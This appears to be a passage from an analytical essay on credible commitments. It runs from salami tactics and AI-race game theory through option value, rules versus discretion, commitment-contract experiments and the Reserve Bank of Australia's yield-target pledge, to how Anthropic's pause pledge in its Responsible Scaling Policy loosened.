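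The tactic works because the defender loses more by enforcing the rule than by giving up any single slice. If each slice is worth 4 to the defender and resisting means losing 20, it makes sense to let each one go. But after ten slices the defender has lost 40. If resisting the first slice had prevented the rest, the defender would have lost only 20.

A published line shows opponents how much they can safely take, and it can also suggest that anything beyond it is available. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June. Historians disagree about how much the speech influenced Stalin, who had approved the attack. Broader evidence suggests that states prefer seizing territory to demanding it with threats. The political scientist Dan Altman counted more than a hundred seizures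 of territory between 1918 and 2016, but only about a dozen cases in which a state gave up territory in response to a public threat.

Vagueness can help here too. Suppose each slice is worth 4 to the rival, and a response would leave it 20 worse off. If the rival knows that the first four slices are safe, it will take all four, but if any slice might bring a response, it will take none once the chance exceeds one in six. The weakness, as with discretion, is that the defender must sometimes lose 20 to punish an offence worth 4, or the rival will learn that the risk is imaginary.

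A small penalty for a small offence is easier to believe. If the defender can make the rival lose 5 for each slice while losing 2 itself, it gains by doing so whenever the penalty stops the next slice. But it has to watch closely and put up with frequent quarrels.

### One AI company stopping alone

If an AI company publishes the test result at which it will stop training, its rivals learn when to go after its customers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies and now works at Anthropic, used a similar argument in February 2026 to defend the company's decision to drop its implied promise to pause even if its rivals did not. He wrote that some companies near the frontier would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab leads.

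Critics replied that caution is a matter of conduct, so a company that keeps pace with careless rivals is no longer the careful one. That is fair about speed, but a company can match its rivals' speed and still take more precautions. Critics also argued that a company that gave up a lead worth billions would be giving a warning people could believe. Karnofsky accepted that this could happen in some circumstances, but expected that in the current climate the company would just look alarmist.

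They are partly arguing about which game the companies are playing. In an assurance game, each company prefers to stop if the other stops, but to race if the other races. A race with one clear leader may be different, because the leader can be far enough ahead to prefer stopping even if the other continues.

| Game | If the rival races, the company prefers to | If the company stops, the rival prefers to |
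|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race | race |
| Assurance game | race | stop |
| One clear leader (the company) | stop | race |

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how the same contest can become any of these. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each can race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, which would be a catastrophe for both. Let *C* be the harm from that catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

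Suppose the winner takes everything and neither state is ahead. At the lowest technological uncertainty the paper illustrates, its formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below about 1.6 and an assurance game when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Suppose instead that one state has a lead, so that it wins 88 per cent of the time if both behave alike, and that *C* is 2. The leader then prefers to pause even if the other state races. Pausing lowers its chance of winning to 62 per cent, but racing too would raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6 to 15 per cent. The other state knows the leader will pause, so it races.

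This is close to the Samaritan's dilemma. The leader could hold the other state back by threatening to resume, but it would rather not carry out the threat. The leader still does better by pausing than by racing, even though the other state exploits the pause.

The same numbers illustrate the argument about alarms. If *C* were 4 instead of 2, the trailing state would stop when the leader stopped. So if a pause persuaded rivals that catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought, they could decide to stop too instead of exploiting it. Karnofsky's prediction assumes that a pause wouldn't change their beliefs much. He may be right, particularly if rivals have similar models and have already drawn their own conclusions from them.

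### What a lone pause might achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly quantifies the exploitation with a model in which three equal AI companies race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each company puts half of its computing power into making its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If all three cut that share to 0.06 per cent, the best level for them jointly, the chance falls to 6 per cent.

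If only one company does so, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. The lone pause therefore achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Gan's formulas imply that the pausing company's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred, but its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth because it is more likely to survive. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles.

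In the model, one company's restraint can make its rivals speed up. For small acts of restraint, their response depends on the number of companies and on the size of the prize compared with what a company keeps if it survives without winning. With two companies, the other always slows down. With three, the rivals speed up if the prize is less than three times that amount, and with four, if it is less than eight times. A company with many competitors should therefore worry more that its restraint will make them go faster.

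The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 per cent from one published scenario and set the strength of competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The model also leaves out both ways a pause might do more. Each company picks one pace and keeps to it, so none can reward another's restraint later, and all already know the risk, so none can learn of it from another's pause.

### Telling the games apart

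In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change pace at any time. Danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If that danger is low, firms that start level can't sustain a joint slowdown, because either would gain by racing. If the danger is high, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, steady restraint and all-out racing are both possible, as in an assurance game. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

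In the model, when the leader slows down, the other firm races until it has caught up, even in the cooperative equilibrium. A rival that keeps racing may therefore be exploiting the pause or about to join it, and the leader can tell which only when the two are level. In one worked example, a leader that slows down until a relentless rival catches up, and then races again, earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. The leader thus loses fairly little by finding out whether its rival will cooperate, provided it can see what the rival is doing. If firms can hide their newest models for long enough, one can build up a lead before the other notices, and restraint may collapse.

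Other observations would help to separate the games:

- A rival that would stop under an enforced agreement, but keeps racing when it can see that others have stopped, is in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, seeing them stop would be enough.
- A rival that rejects even an enforced joint stop prefers the race itself. Neither reciprocity nor reassurance will move it.
- If a leader doesn't resume when a trailing rival keeps going, its threat to do so was probably empty.
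- A company whose recklessness mainly endangers itself is less of a problem. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development is half as fast again, but a company that chooses it may lose all its own winnings, so a careful rival can afford to fall behind for a while.

Public statements do little to show whether AI labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because people in either could be willing to stop together but not alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's and Meta's chief scientists, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

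What companies do for each other voluntarily is more informative. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive said the company would match a commitment by Anthropic on evaluators. That looks like an assurance game, but such a commitment requires far less sacrifice than halting a training run. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Fudenberg and Koh note that Musk has since voiced support for pacing, though voicing support also requires little sacrifice.

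It is also unclear how much a company loses by holding back. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that talk of slowing down had unsettled some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If investors thought the delay would cost little, rivals have less reason to treat it as a warning. Better evidence will come if a competitor catches up during the delay and has to decide whether to keep going.

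## How uncertainty changes the value of a pledge

Even a pledge that no rival can exploit may turn out to be a mistake, because its maker has to commit before he knows how things will go. If he waits, he will know more but may lose his resolve. Economists have studied these two problems mostly separately, and the two lines of work lead to opposite advice.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir. Flooding it now would bring a gain of 2 in the first year. After that, the result depends on something nobody knows yet, such as how much people will come to value the valley as it was. The reservoir is equally likely to bring a further gain of 20 or a loss of 16. Flooding now is therefore worth 4 on average (2 + 10 − 8). If the only alternative were to leave the valley alone for ever, the government should go ahead.

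But if it will know the answer within a year, it can wait, give up the first 2, and flood the valley only if the news is good, which is worth 10 on average. The difference of 6 is option value, the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about natural environments that development would destroy. The argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since all the figures above are plain averages. Waiting is better only because the government can act on what it learns.

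Twenty years later Avinash Dixit, who was one of the economists who modelled the Cuban missile crisis, and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment. A firm may be right to put off building a factory even though it expects the factory to make money. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two ideas relate, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning to a government that has already held off. In the valley that is 8, because a delayed decision is worth 10 with the news and 2 without it. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is what the government gains by holding off, which is 6. The difference of 2 is the first year's benefit, which the government loses by waiting.

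The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the government could later drain the reservoir and restore the valley at no cost, it should flood the valley at once and see what happens. It also has no reason to wait if it will never learn anything new, because waiting would only lose the first year's benefit.

A pledge is irreversible to the extent that its maker can't easily go back on it. Irreversibility makes a pledge more credible, but it also increases what the maker would have gained by waiting for better information first.

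### Why a rule can beat good judgement

In the valley example, nobody changes their behaviour because of what they expect the government to do later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) examines cases where people do, which can leave a government worse off if it keeps its options open.

One of their examples is also about flooding. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People who understand this build the houses, and the government then pays for the dams and levees. If they had been sure the government would refuse, they would have built somewhere else. The government is much like Buchanan's Samaritan. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, it would be best to let everyone copy it, but a government that did so would discourage the next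 inventor.

Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that normal unemployment is 5 per cent and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. Society's total loss is 4 for each point of unemployment, plus half the square of the inflation rate.

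| | Inflation | Unemployment | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect no inflation, and there is none | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| People expect no inflation, but the central bank surprises them | 2% | 4% | 18 |
| People expect the surprise | 2% | 5% | 22 |

A central bank that chooses what is best at each moment will always choose 2 per cent inflation. People come to expect it, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A bank that could bind itself to zero inflation would keep the cost at 20. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" to end up with the worse outcome. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this can happen even when all households are identical, so it doesn't require a conflict between interest groups.

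Kydland and Prescott want policymakers to follow rules that are simple enough for everyone to notice a departure, and hard to change except in an emergency. They suggest, for example, that Congress set monetary and fiscal rules by law, with any new rule taking effect only after two years. The delay would make it almost impossible to surprise anyone, but it would also stop the government from responding to real news for two years unless it could declare an emergency. Someone would then have to judge what counts as an emergency.

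They knew the future is uncertain but regarded this as a side issue, because a rule can specify different actions for different observable circumstances. If its author could list all the circumstances that matter, he could have both commitment and flexibility. The two conflict when he can't foresee what will matter, or when only the person bound by the rule can observe it.

### A floor with freedom above it

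*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines the second of these cases. It describes a saver who knows that he will later be tempted to spend too much, but also that he will know by then how badly he needs the money. A contract could allow for that need if an outsider could check it. Since nobody can, the saver could always claim to be in need.

They measure temptation by a number β. When the moment comes to spend, the saver gives future benefits only a fraction β of the weight that he gave them when he was planning. If β is 1, he isn't tempted at all. Suppose that there are two kinds of month, and that spending now is worth 0.8 times its usual value to him in an easy month and 1.2 times in a hard one. Their results for two states imply the following:

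- If β is below 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, he should fix his savings at one level for every month. His temptation in an easy month is so strong that it outweighs the difference between the months.
- If β is a little above 0.67, he should let himself save less in hard months, though he will then spend more in them than he would ideally have planned.
- If β is close enough to 1, he can allow himself two levels of saving and trust himself to pick the right one each month. If his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his spending, this works when β is above about 0.82.

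With a continuous range of needs, the best arrangement always requires the same savings from everyone whose need is above some level. Someone who spent the most would be spending more than he had planned for even the most severe need, so there is no good reason to leave him a choice at that extreme. Under a condition on how common different needs are, the best arrangement is a minimum savings requirement, and the saver is free to save more.

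Amador and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could justify a cap on government spending or a minimum period of schooling. For pledges in general, this reasoning suggests committing to a minimum standard that would make sense in nearly all circumstances and leaving the rest to later judgement.

Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of this work. The original paper had concluded that with two states the saver never needs a penalty that wastes money. Ambrus and Egorov showed that such a penalty can be part of the best contract, and that it can fall on the person with the greatest need. An optional penalty works a little like an escape clause, since the saver will pay it only if his reason for spending is strong enough.

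### A simple test

One short calculation covers both sides of the argument. Suppose someone is considering a pledge to do something that will be worthwhile only if a forecast comes true. The forecast could be about inflation, a war or, for an AI company, how dangerous its future models will be.

Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right. Doing what he pledged leaves him better off by *B* if the forecast is right, and being bound to do it leaves him worse off by *L* if the forecast is wrong. The pledge is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average.

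Without a pledge, he loses nothing when the forecast is wrong, because he just doesn't act. When it is right, temptation spoils the right act with probability *t*, so keeping his discretion is worth *p*(1 − *t*)*B*. Subtracting this from the value of the pledge gives *ptB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. He should therefore bind himself only if

*ptB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*L* + *tB*).

With *B* = 10, *L* = 30 and *t* = 0.5, *p* must exceed 30/35, or 0.857. If temptation is stronger, with *t* = 0.9, *p* must exceed 30/39, or 0.769. The table gives the threshold for *p* at other values, keeping *B* at 10.

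| Chance that temptation spoils the right act (*t*) | *L* = 10 | *L* = 30 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.857 | 0.952 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.769 | 0.917 |

A pledge can be worth making on average and still be worse than keeping discretion. At *p* = 0.8, with *t* = 0.5 and *L* = 30, the pledge is worth 2 on average, but discretion is worth 4. Someone who expects to give in to temptation half the time still does better without the pledge, because he avoids the loss he would suffer if it proved mistaken.

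Overconfidence can also lead to losses. With the same *t* and *L*, a person who thinks *p* is 0.9 expects to gain 1.5 by binding himself. If *p* is really 0.8, he loses 2 on average.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Other people's reactions.** In Kydland and Prescott's examples, and in Schelling's, a pledge is useful because it changes what others do. This can make *B* much larger. If others exploit the pledge, it can also make *L* larger.
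- **The chance to wait and bind later.** At *p* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.5, binding now is worth 6 and never binding is worth 4.5. If the news arrives before the temptation does, he can bind himself then, only if the forecast was right, which is worth 9. Waiting is better than binding now if there is more than a one in three chance that the news comes first.
- **Mistakes made with full discretion.** The calculation assumes that a person who has kept his options open will recognise a wrong forecast and lose nothing. In practice he may misread the evidence and act anyway.
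- **Temptation that affects judgement.** Someone who wants to get out of an unpleasant duty has a motive to decide that the forecast was wrong. Other people can't easily distinguish his excuse from an honest change of mind, and he may not be able to either.
- **Pledges that don't hold.** The calculation assumes that once he has made the pledge, temptation can no longer spoil the act.

### People who paid for commitments that hurt them

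Field experiments show that the last assumption often fails. Economists have offered people contracts that penalise them for not doing what they say they want to do. Many people signed, and a large share of them then failed and paid the penalty.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, describes an experiment with a small bank in the southern Philippines and 913 people in poorer neighbourhoods who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. John offered a randomly chosen half an account that committed them to regular deposits, usually every week. Anyone who fell three deposits behind would lose a sum they had chosen themselves, which would go to charity. The minimum was 150 pesos, or 250 for larger savings goals, which is roughly a day's wage.

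Of the 423 people who heard the offer, 114 accepted. On average, people who received the offer saved 429 pesos more at the bank than the control group, whose savings rose by only 27 pesos. But 63 of the 114, or 55 per cent, defaulted and paid the penalty.

Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well. Emergencies such as illness or a lost job struck about 2.8 per cent of people a week, so even if every emergency had caused a default, about three of the 114 would have dropped out in the first week. In fact, 35 made no deposits after the opening one. Four in five had chosen the lowest penalty allowed. John's explanation is that they knew they had trouble saving but wrongly thought a small penalty would be enough to make them do it. In support of this, people who showed signs of inconsistent preferences were less likely to sign if they also admitted to strong temptation. They may have realised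 that the contract was too weak for them.

The same contract suited other people well. Fifty-one completed their savings plans, and two-thirds of those signed up for another round. Savings rose on average even though the majority had losses, so an average gain isn't enough to tell whether a commitment is good for the people who choose it.

In *Self-control and demand for preventive health*, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020) followed about 1,725 adults in four villages in rural Punjab, India, who had high blood pressure or were at risk of it. Doctors held weekly clinics, and each person was supposed to go three times in six months. Some people could sign a fixed contract and pay 135 rupees in advance, which covered three visits at the normal price of 30 rupees each, plus 45 rupees that they would get back in equal parts as they attended. Others could choose the size of the refundable part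 themselves. Half of each group, and half of a control group with no contract, also received half-price coupons.

About 14 per cent bought a contract at full price, and 26 to 39 per cent bought one with the discount. Depending on the contract, 62 to 77 per cent of buyers never saw the doctor. Among people offered no discount, 8.9 per cent of those without a contract made at least one visit, compared with 9.5 per cent of those offered the fixed contract and 9.9 per cent of those offered the flexible one. Those differences are too small to mean anything, and blood pressure didn't improve either.

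People seem to have wanted only a weak commitment. More than 80 per cent of those who could choose the refundable amount set it at zero. A reminder two weeks before the end made no difference, so forgetfulness is not a good explanation. Using the same measure of temptation as Amador and colleagues, Bai and colleagues estimated that people's β averaged about 0.37, while people believed it was about 0.80. Those estimates depend on a model of how people decide, but the evidence that prepaid visits went unused does not.

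In the third experiment the contracts did change behaviour. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who chooses commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more than the certain one, so the only reason to choose it was to make oneself go. Sixty-four per cent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16. A randomly selected group given the 12-visit contract made 3.5 more visits on average.

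Carrera and colleagues also offered people $80 on condition that they went to the gym *less* often than each target. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. About half of those who had signed up to go more also signed up to go less, which makes no sense as self-control. Some people apparently misjudge what such offers are worth, or tend to accept whatever they are offered.

When Carrera and colleagues showed people their own past attendance and told them that members usually overestimate how often they will go, fewer wanted the contracts. The estimated average loss to those who signed was $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract. A payment for each visit could have produced the same extra exercise more efficiently.

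In the Philippines and in Punjab, people's main mistake was to underestimate their own temptation. They chose a commitment too weak to overcome it, so they paid the penalty and did not get *B* either. If *B* is 10 and a pledge holds 45 per cent of the time, about the completion rate in John's experiment, signing is worthwhile only if the penalty is below roughly 8. But lowering the penalty may make the pledge fail more often.

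A larger penalty with an easier target may work better. John cites a study of data-entry workers who set their own daily targets and forfeited half their earnings if they fell short. They chose cautious targets and met them 97 per cent of the time.

These were individuals making small private decisions, often for the first time. Governments and large companies have professional forecasters, boards and a public that is watching. That should help them, but it also means many more people act on what they say.

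### The Reserve Bank of Australia's pledge

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the Yield Target* examines what went wrong with a very public pledge the central bank made in 2020. When the pandemic began, the Bank feared mass unemployment and years of economic damage. Its forecasts in May 2020 implied the country's worst peacetime contraction since the Great Depression. It had already cut its main interest rate, the cash rate, to 0.25 per cent in March and had little room to cut further. So it tried to lower longer-term interest rates by telling people what it would do in future.

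The Reserve Bank of Australia said it would not raise the cash rate until it was confident that inflation would stay within its target band of 2 to 3 per cent. It also set a target of about 0.25 per cent for the yield on three-year government bonds, which is the annual return to a buyer. If the yield rose above the target, the Bank would buy bonds to push it back down. Many Australian loans have interest rates fixed for up to three years, so this was a fairly direct way of making borrowing cheaper.

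The first statement set a condition and gave no date, but the Bank soon added dates. In October 2020 it moved its target from a bond that matured in April 2023 to one that matured in April 2024. In November it lowered both the target and the cash rate to 0.10 per cent, and said it didn't expect to raise the cash rate for at least three years. In February 2021 it said the conditions for a rise would not be met "until 2024 at the earliest". At that time it expected underlying inflation, which leaves out unusually large price changes, to be only 1.75 per cent in mid-2023, with unemployment at 5.25 per cent.

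The economy recovered much faster than the Bank had forecast. On 27 October 2021 official figures showed that prices had risen by 3 per cent in a year and that underlying inflation was 2.1 per cent. Underlying inflation had reached the target band, though the Bank had forecast that it would still be below the band almost two years later.

The Bank now had to either spend heavily to defend a target that investors no longer believed in or let the yield rise. The Governor, Philip Lowe, decided not to buy any bonds before the next Board meeting, a few days later. Traders took this to mean the target was finished. Between late Thursday morning and the close of trading on Friday, the yield rose from 0.24 to 0.77 per cent. The Board formally dropped the target on 2 November.

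Even then, the Bank said it was "still entirely possible" that the cash rate would stay where it was until 2024. It raised the rate in May 2022. By November 2022 the rate had reached 2.85 per cent and annual inflation was 7.3 per cent.

In its first review, published in June 2022, the Bank called the exit "disorderly" and said it had done some damage to the Bank's reputation. It put the likely cost of the bonds bought to defend the target at between one and two billion Australian dollars. Cole (2022) reported in *Australia central bank concedes yield target exit was disorderly, damaging* that the Bank was unlikely to use such a target again. The wider bond-buying programme cost much more, and according to Banking Day's *The year in review*, the Bank did not expect to pay the government a dividend for several years.

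A second review that November, of the Bank's guidance on interest rates, was harsher. MNI's *RBA Took 'Considerable' Hit to Reputation* reports that the Bank conceded many people saw the change as a broken promise. The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022) reports that the Bank also acknowledged public anger about mortgage bills.

The Bank had never promised low rates whatever happened, since its guidance on the cash rate always depended on inflation. But a date is easier to remember than a condition, and the yield target made the date look firmer. Most investors took the target as a commitment to hold the yield down until the bond matured. The Bank had said it would end the target before it raised the cash rate, but it had not explained how it might end the target early.

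The Board had considered uncertainty, and its reasoning was close to an argument from option value. If the economy did badly, the Bank could do little more, so it wanted to give as much support as possible. If the economy did well, it could simply adjust its policy. The last point was true of the cash rate but not of the yield target, which the Bank couldn't drop without surprising everyone who had relied on it.

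The bad outcome doesn't prove the original decision was foolish. Other central banks also failed to predict the inflation, and in March 2020 the danger of a deep slump was real. The stronger criticism is that the Bank extended the pledge as conditions improved, and then kept it too long. In its own review, the Bank accepts much of this criticism, at least with hindsight.

### How lock-in works

The Bank had several chances to leave more cheaply. Its review mentions these decisions, and gives the reasons why it stayed.

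| Date | What the Bank could have done | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Keep the target on the April 2023 bond | It feared that this would weaken its message of support |
| February–March 2021 | Treat rising yields as a reason to review or end the target | Inflation and employment were still far from its goals, and vaccination had barely begun |
| July 2021 | End the target, as well as deciding not to extend it | It wanted insurance against new outbreaks |

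In August and September 2021 the yield on the target bond fell close to zero, well below the target. Investors were happy to hold the bond at that price without the Bank's support. If the Bank had ended the target then, the yield would probably have moved much less than it did in October, although lockdowns in Sydney and Melbourne gave the Bank a reason to keep the target.

Meanwhile, investors bought bonds that were worth holding only if rates stayed low, and banks competed to offer cheap fixed-rate mortgages, which reached almost 45 per cent of new housing loans. Housing loan commitments rose by as much as 77 per cent after March 2020, and house prices by as much as 25 per cent. The pledge doesn't explain the whole boom, because government grants and a shift in demand towards houses also contributed. But each month the pledge lasted, more people took on debts or made investments that would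 cost them more if the policy suddenly changed.

A pledge is useful because others believe it and plan around it, but those plans also make it harder to abandon. This lock-in can keep a pledge going after the case for it has weakened. Using the figures from the simple test and leaving temptation aside, suppose that *B* is 10 and that being wrong to the end means a loss of 30. Before anyone has relied on the pledge, its maker can drop it without loss, and he should do so if *p* falls below 0.75.

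Now suppose he has doubts halfway through, when other people's plans mean he would lose 12 by leaving. If he stays, he expects 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is better than losing 12 as long as *p* is above 0.45. At *p* = 0.6, he expects to lose only 6 by staying, so he is right to keep a pledge that he would no longer make, although there is still a 40 per cent chance that he will lose 30. Anyone using the test before making a pledge should therefore set *L* to what they would lose by leaving when they are likely to discover a mistake, which may be much more than on the first day.

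Waiting to abandon a pledge also gives other people an incentive to get out first. By October 2021 investors could earn much more on bonds with slightly later maturity dates, so they sold the target bond. To hold its yield down, the Bank would have had to buy still more of a bond it already owned a large share of. The target also helped fewer borrowers by then, because other interest rates had risen despite it.

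The Bank also accepts that the episode could make similar commitments less effective in future. If it ever sets another yield target, it wants the period to be short enough that it can be very confident of keeping to it. A shorter pledge leaves less time for the forecast to fail, which raises *p*, and less time for other people to make plans that rely on it, which keeps *L* down. The Bank also now sees advantages in keeping the target on one bond as it approaches maturity, so that the commitment expires unless the Board makes a new one.

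## An AI company's pause pledge and the forecasts behind it

The Reserve Bank of Australia could see that its forecast had failed, because the inflation figures came out on a known date. In 2023 Anthropic made a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing AI models if its safeguards fell short of a stated standard. The pledge depended on how dangerous its future models would be, which was much harder to measure than inflation. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, but delayed its next model anyway nine months later.

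### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. In announcing the third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that the first was meant to deal with risks that did not exist yet but might appear quickly. The company therefore made promises of the form "if this happens, we will do that". For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

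In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could follow the safety procedures (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

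Anthropic wanted its policy to bind the company and influence others. Making safeguards a condition for launching a model would push people inside the company to build them quickly. Rivals might copy the policy, and evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold might persuade governments to act. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that a long voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He had developed the idea behind the policy with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He was mostly counting on a company that had called a safeguard essential to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of admitting it didn't have it.

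### How the pledge loosened

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of the changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced the pause pledge |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced pre-set tests with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold; moved regular testing from every three months to every six; made the required safeguards less specific |
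| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral pause pledge; added public safety goals and regular reports on risk |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefined some thresholds; changed the rules for outside review |

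Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2024, after trying to follow the first version for a year. It admitted some small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Some of the original rules had also worked badly. Testing every three months had pushed teams to test often rather than well, and nobody could reliably estimate the safety margin that the tests were supposed to include. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

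The timing of the two changes in 2025 makes them look less routine. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had defended the policy by pointing out that the company would have to set the conditions for halting after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.1 removed that requirement on 31 March 2025, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May. Also in May, version 2.2 dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security withstand sophisticated insiders. The previous version had made an exception only for the most capable ones working for a state.

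Anthropic defended both changes, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels and that, at this stage, it was more worried about large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards than about an employee stealing the weights. These arguments are sensible, but in both cases the company relaxed a requirement at about the time it would have had to meet it. Mowshowitz lists this among the policy's failures.

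Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The strict standards, which require a developer to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, became recommendations that the company said it could not commit to following alone. It promised instead to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals on which it would grade itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts would have to review the reports once the company's models became capable enough.

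None of the four revisions that followed restored the pledge. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had cut material from a public Risk Report. It also narrowed access to the complete reports from all regular staff to a group of at least 200.

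### The forecasts that failed

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says a rigid commitment makes the wrong act harder later if its author foresaw the future well enough, but otherwise it can get in the way of the right one. He came to think that good binding commitments were harder to write than he had assumed. In Anthropic's case, at least three expectations turned out to be wrong.

The company expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model had become dangerous. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping amateurs to build chemical or biological weapons. The models passed most of the tests that were quick to run, but those tests didn't show how much the models would help a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such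 trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after activating the safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic had similar trouble with another threshold, which was whether a model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do so, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". It has since redefined its main threshold for AI research twice.

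Karnofsky calls the gap between "we can't show it is safe" and "we can show it is dangerous" a grey zone. He had imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious harm, but late enough for its warning to convince the world. Anthropic has instead spent a long time in the grey zone and may stay there for years.

Anthropic also expected governments to follow with rules. Karnofsky points out that companies introduced these policies when the prospects for regulation were near their peak. Leading scientists had just begun to warn publicly of catastrophe, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's policy helped inform those rules. But by February 2026 no government was close to requiring a pause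 when safeguards fell short, and the American government had become more interested in winning the AI race. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged what the environment would look like.

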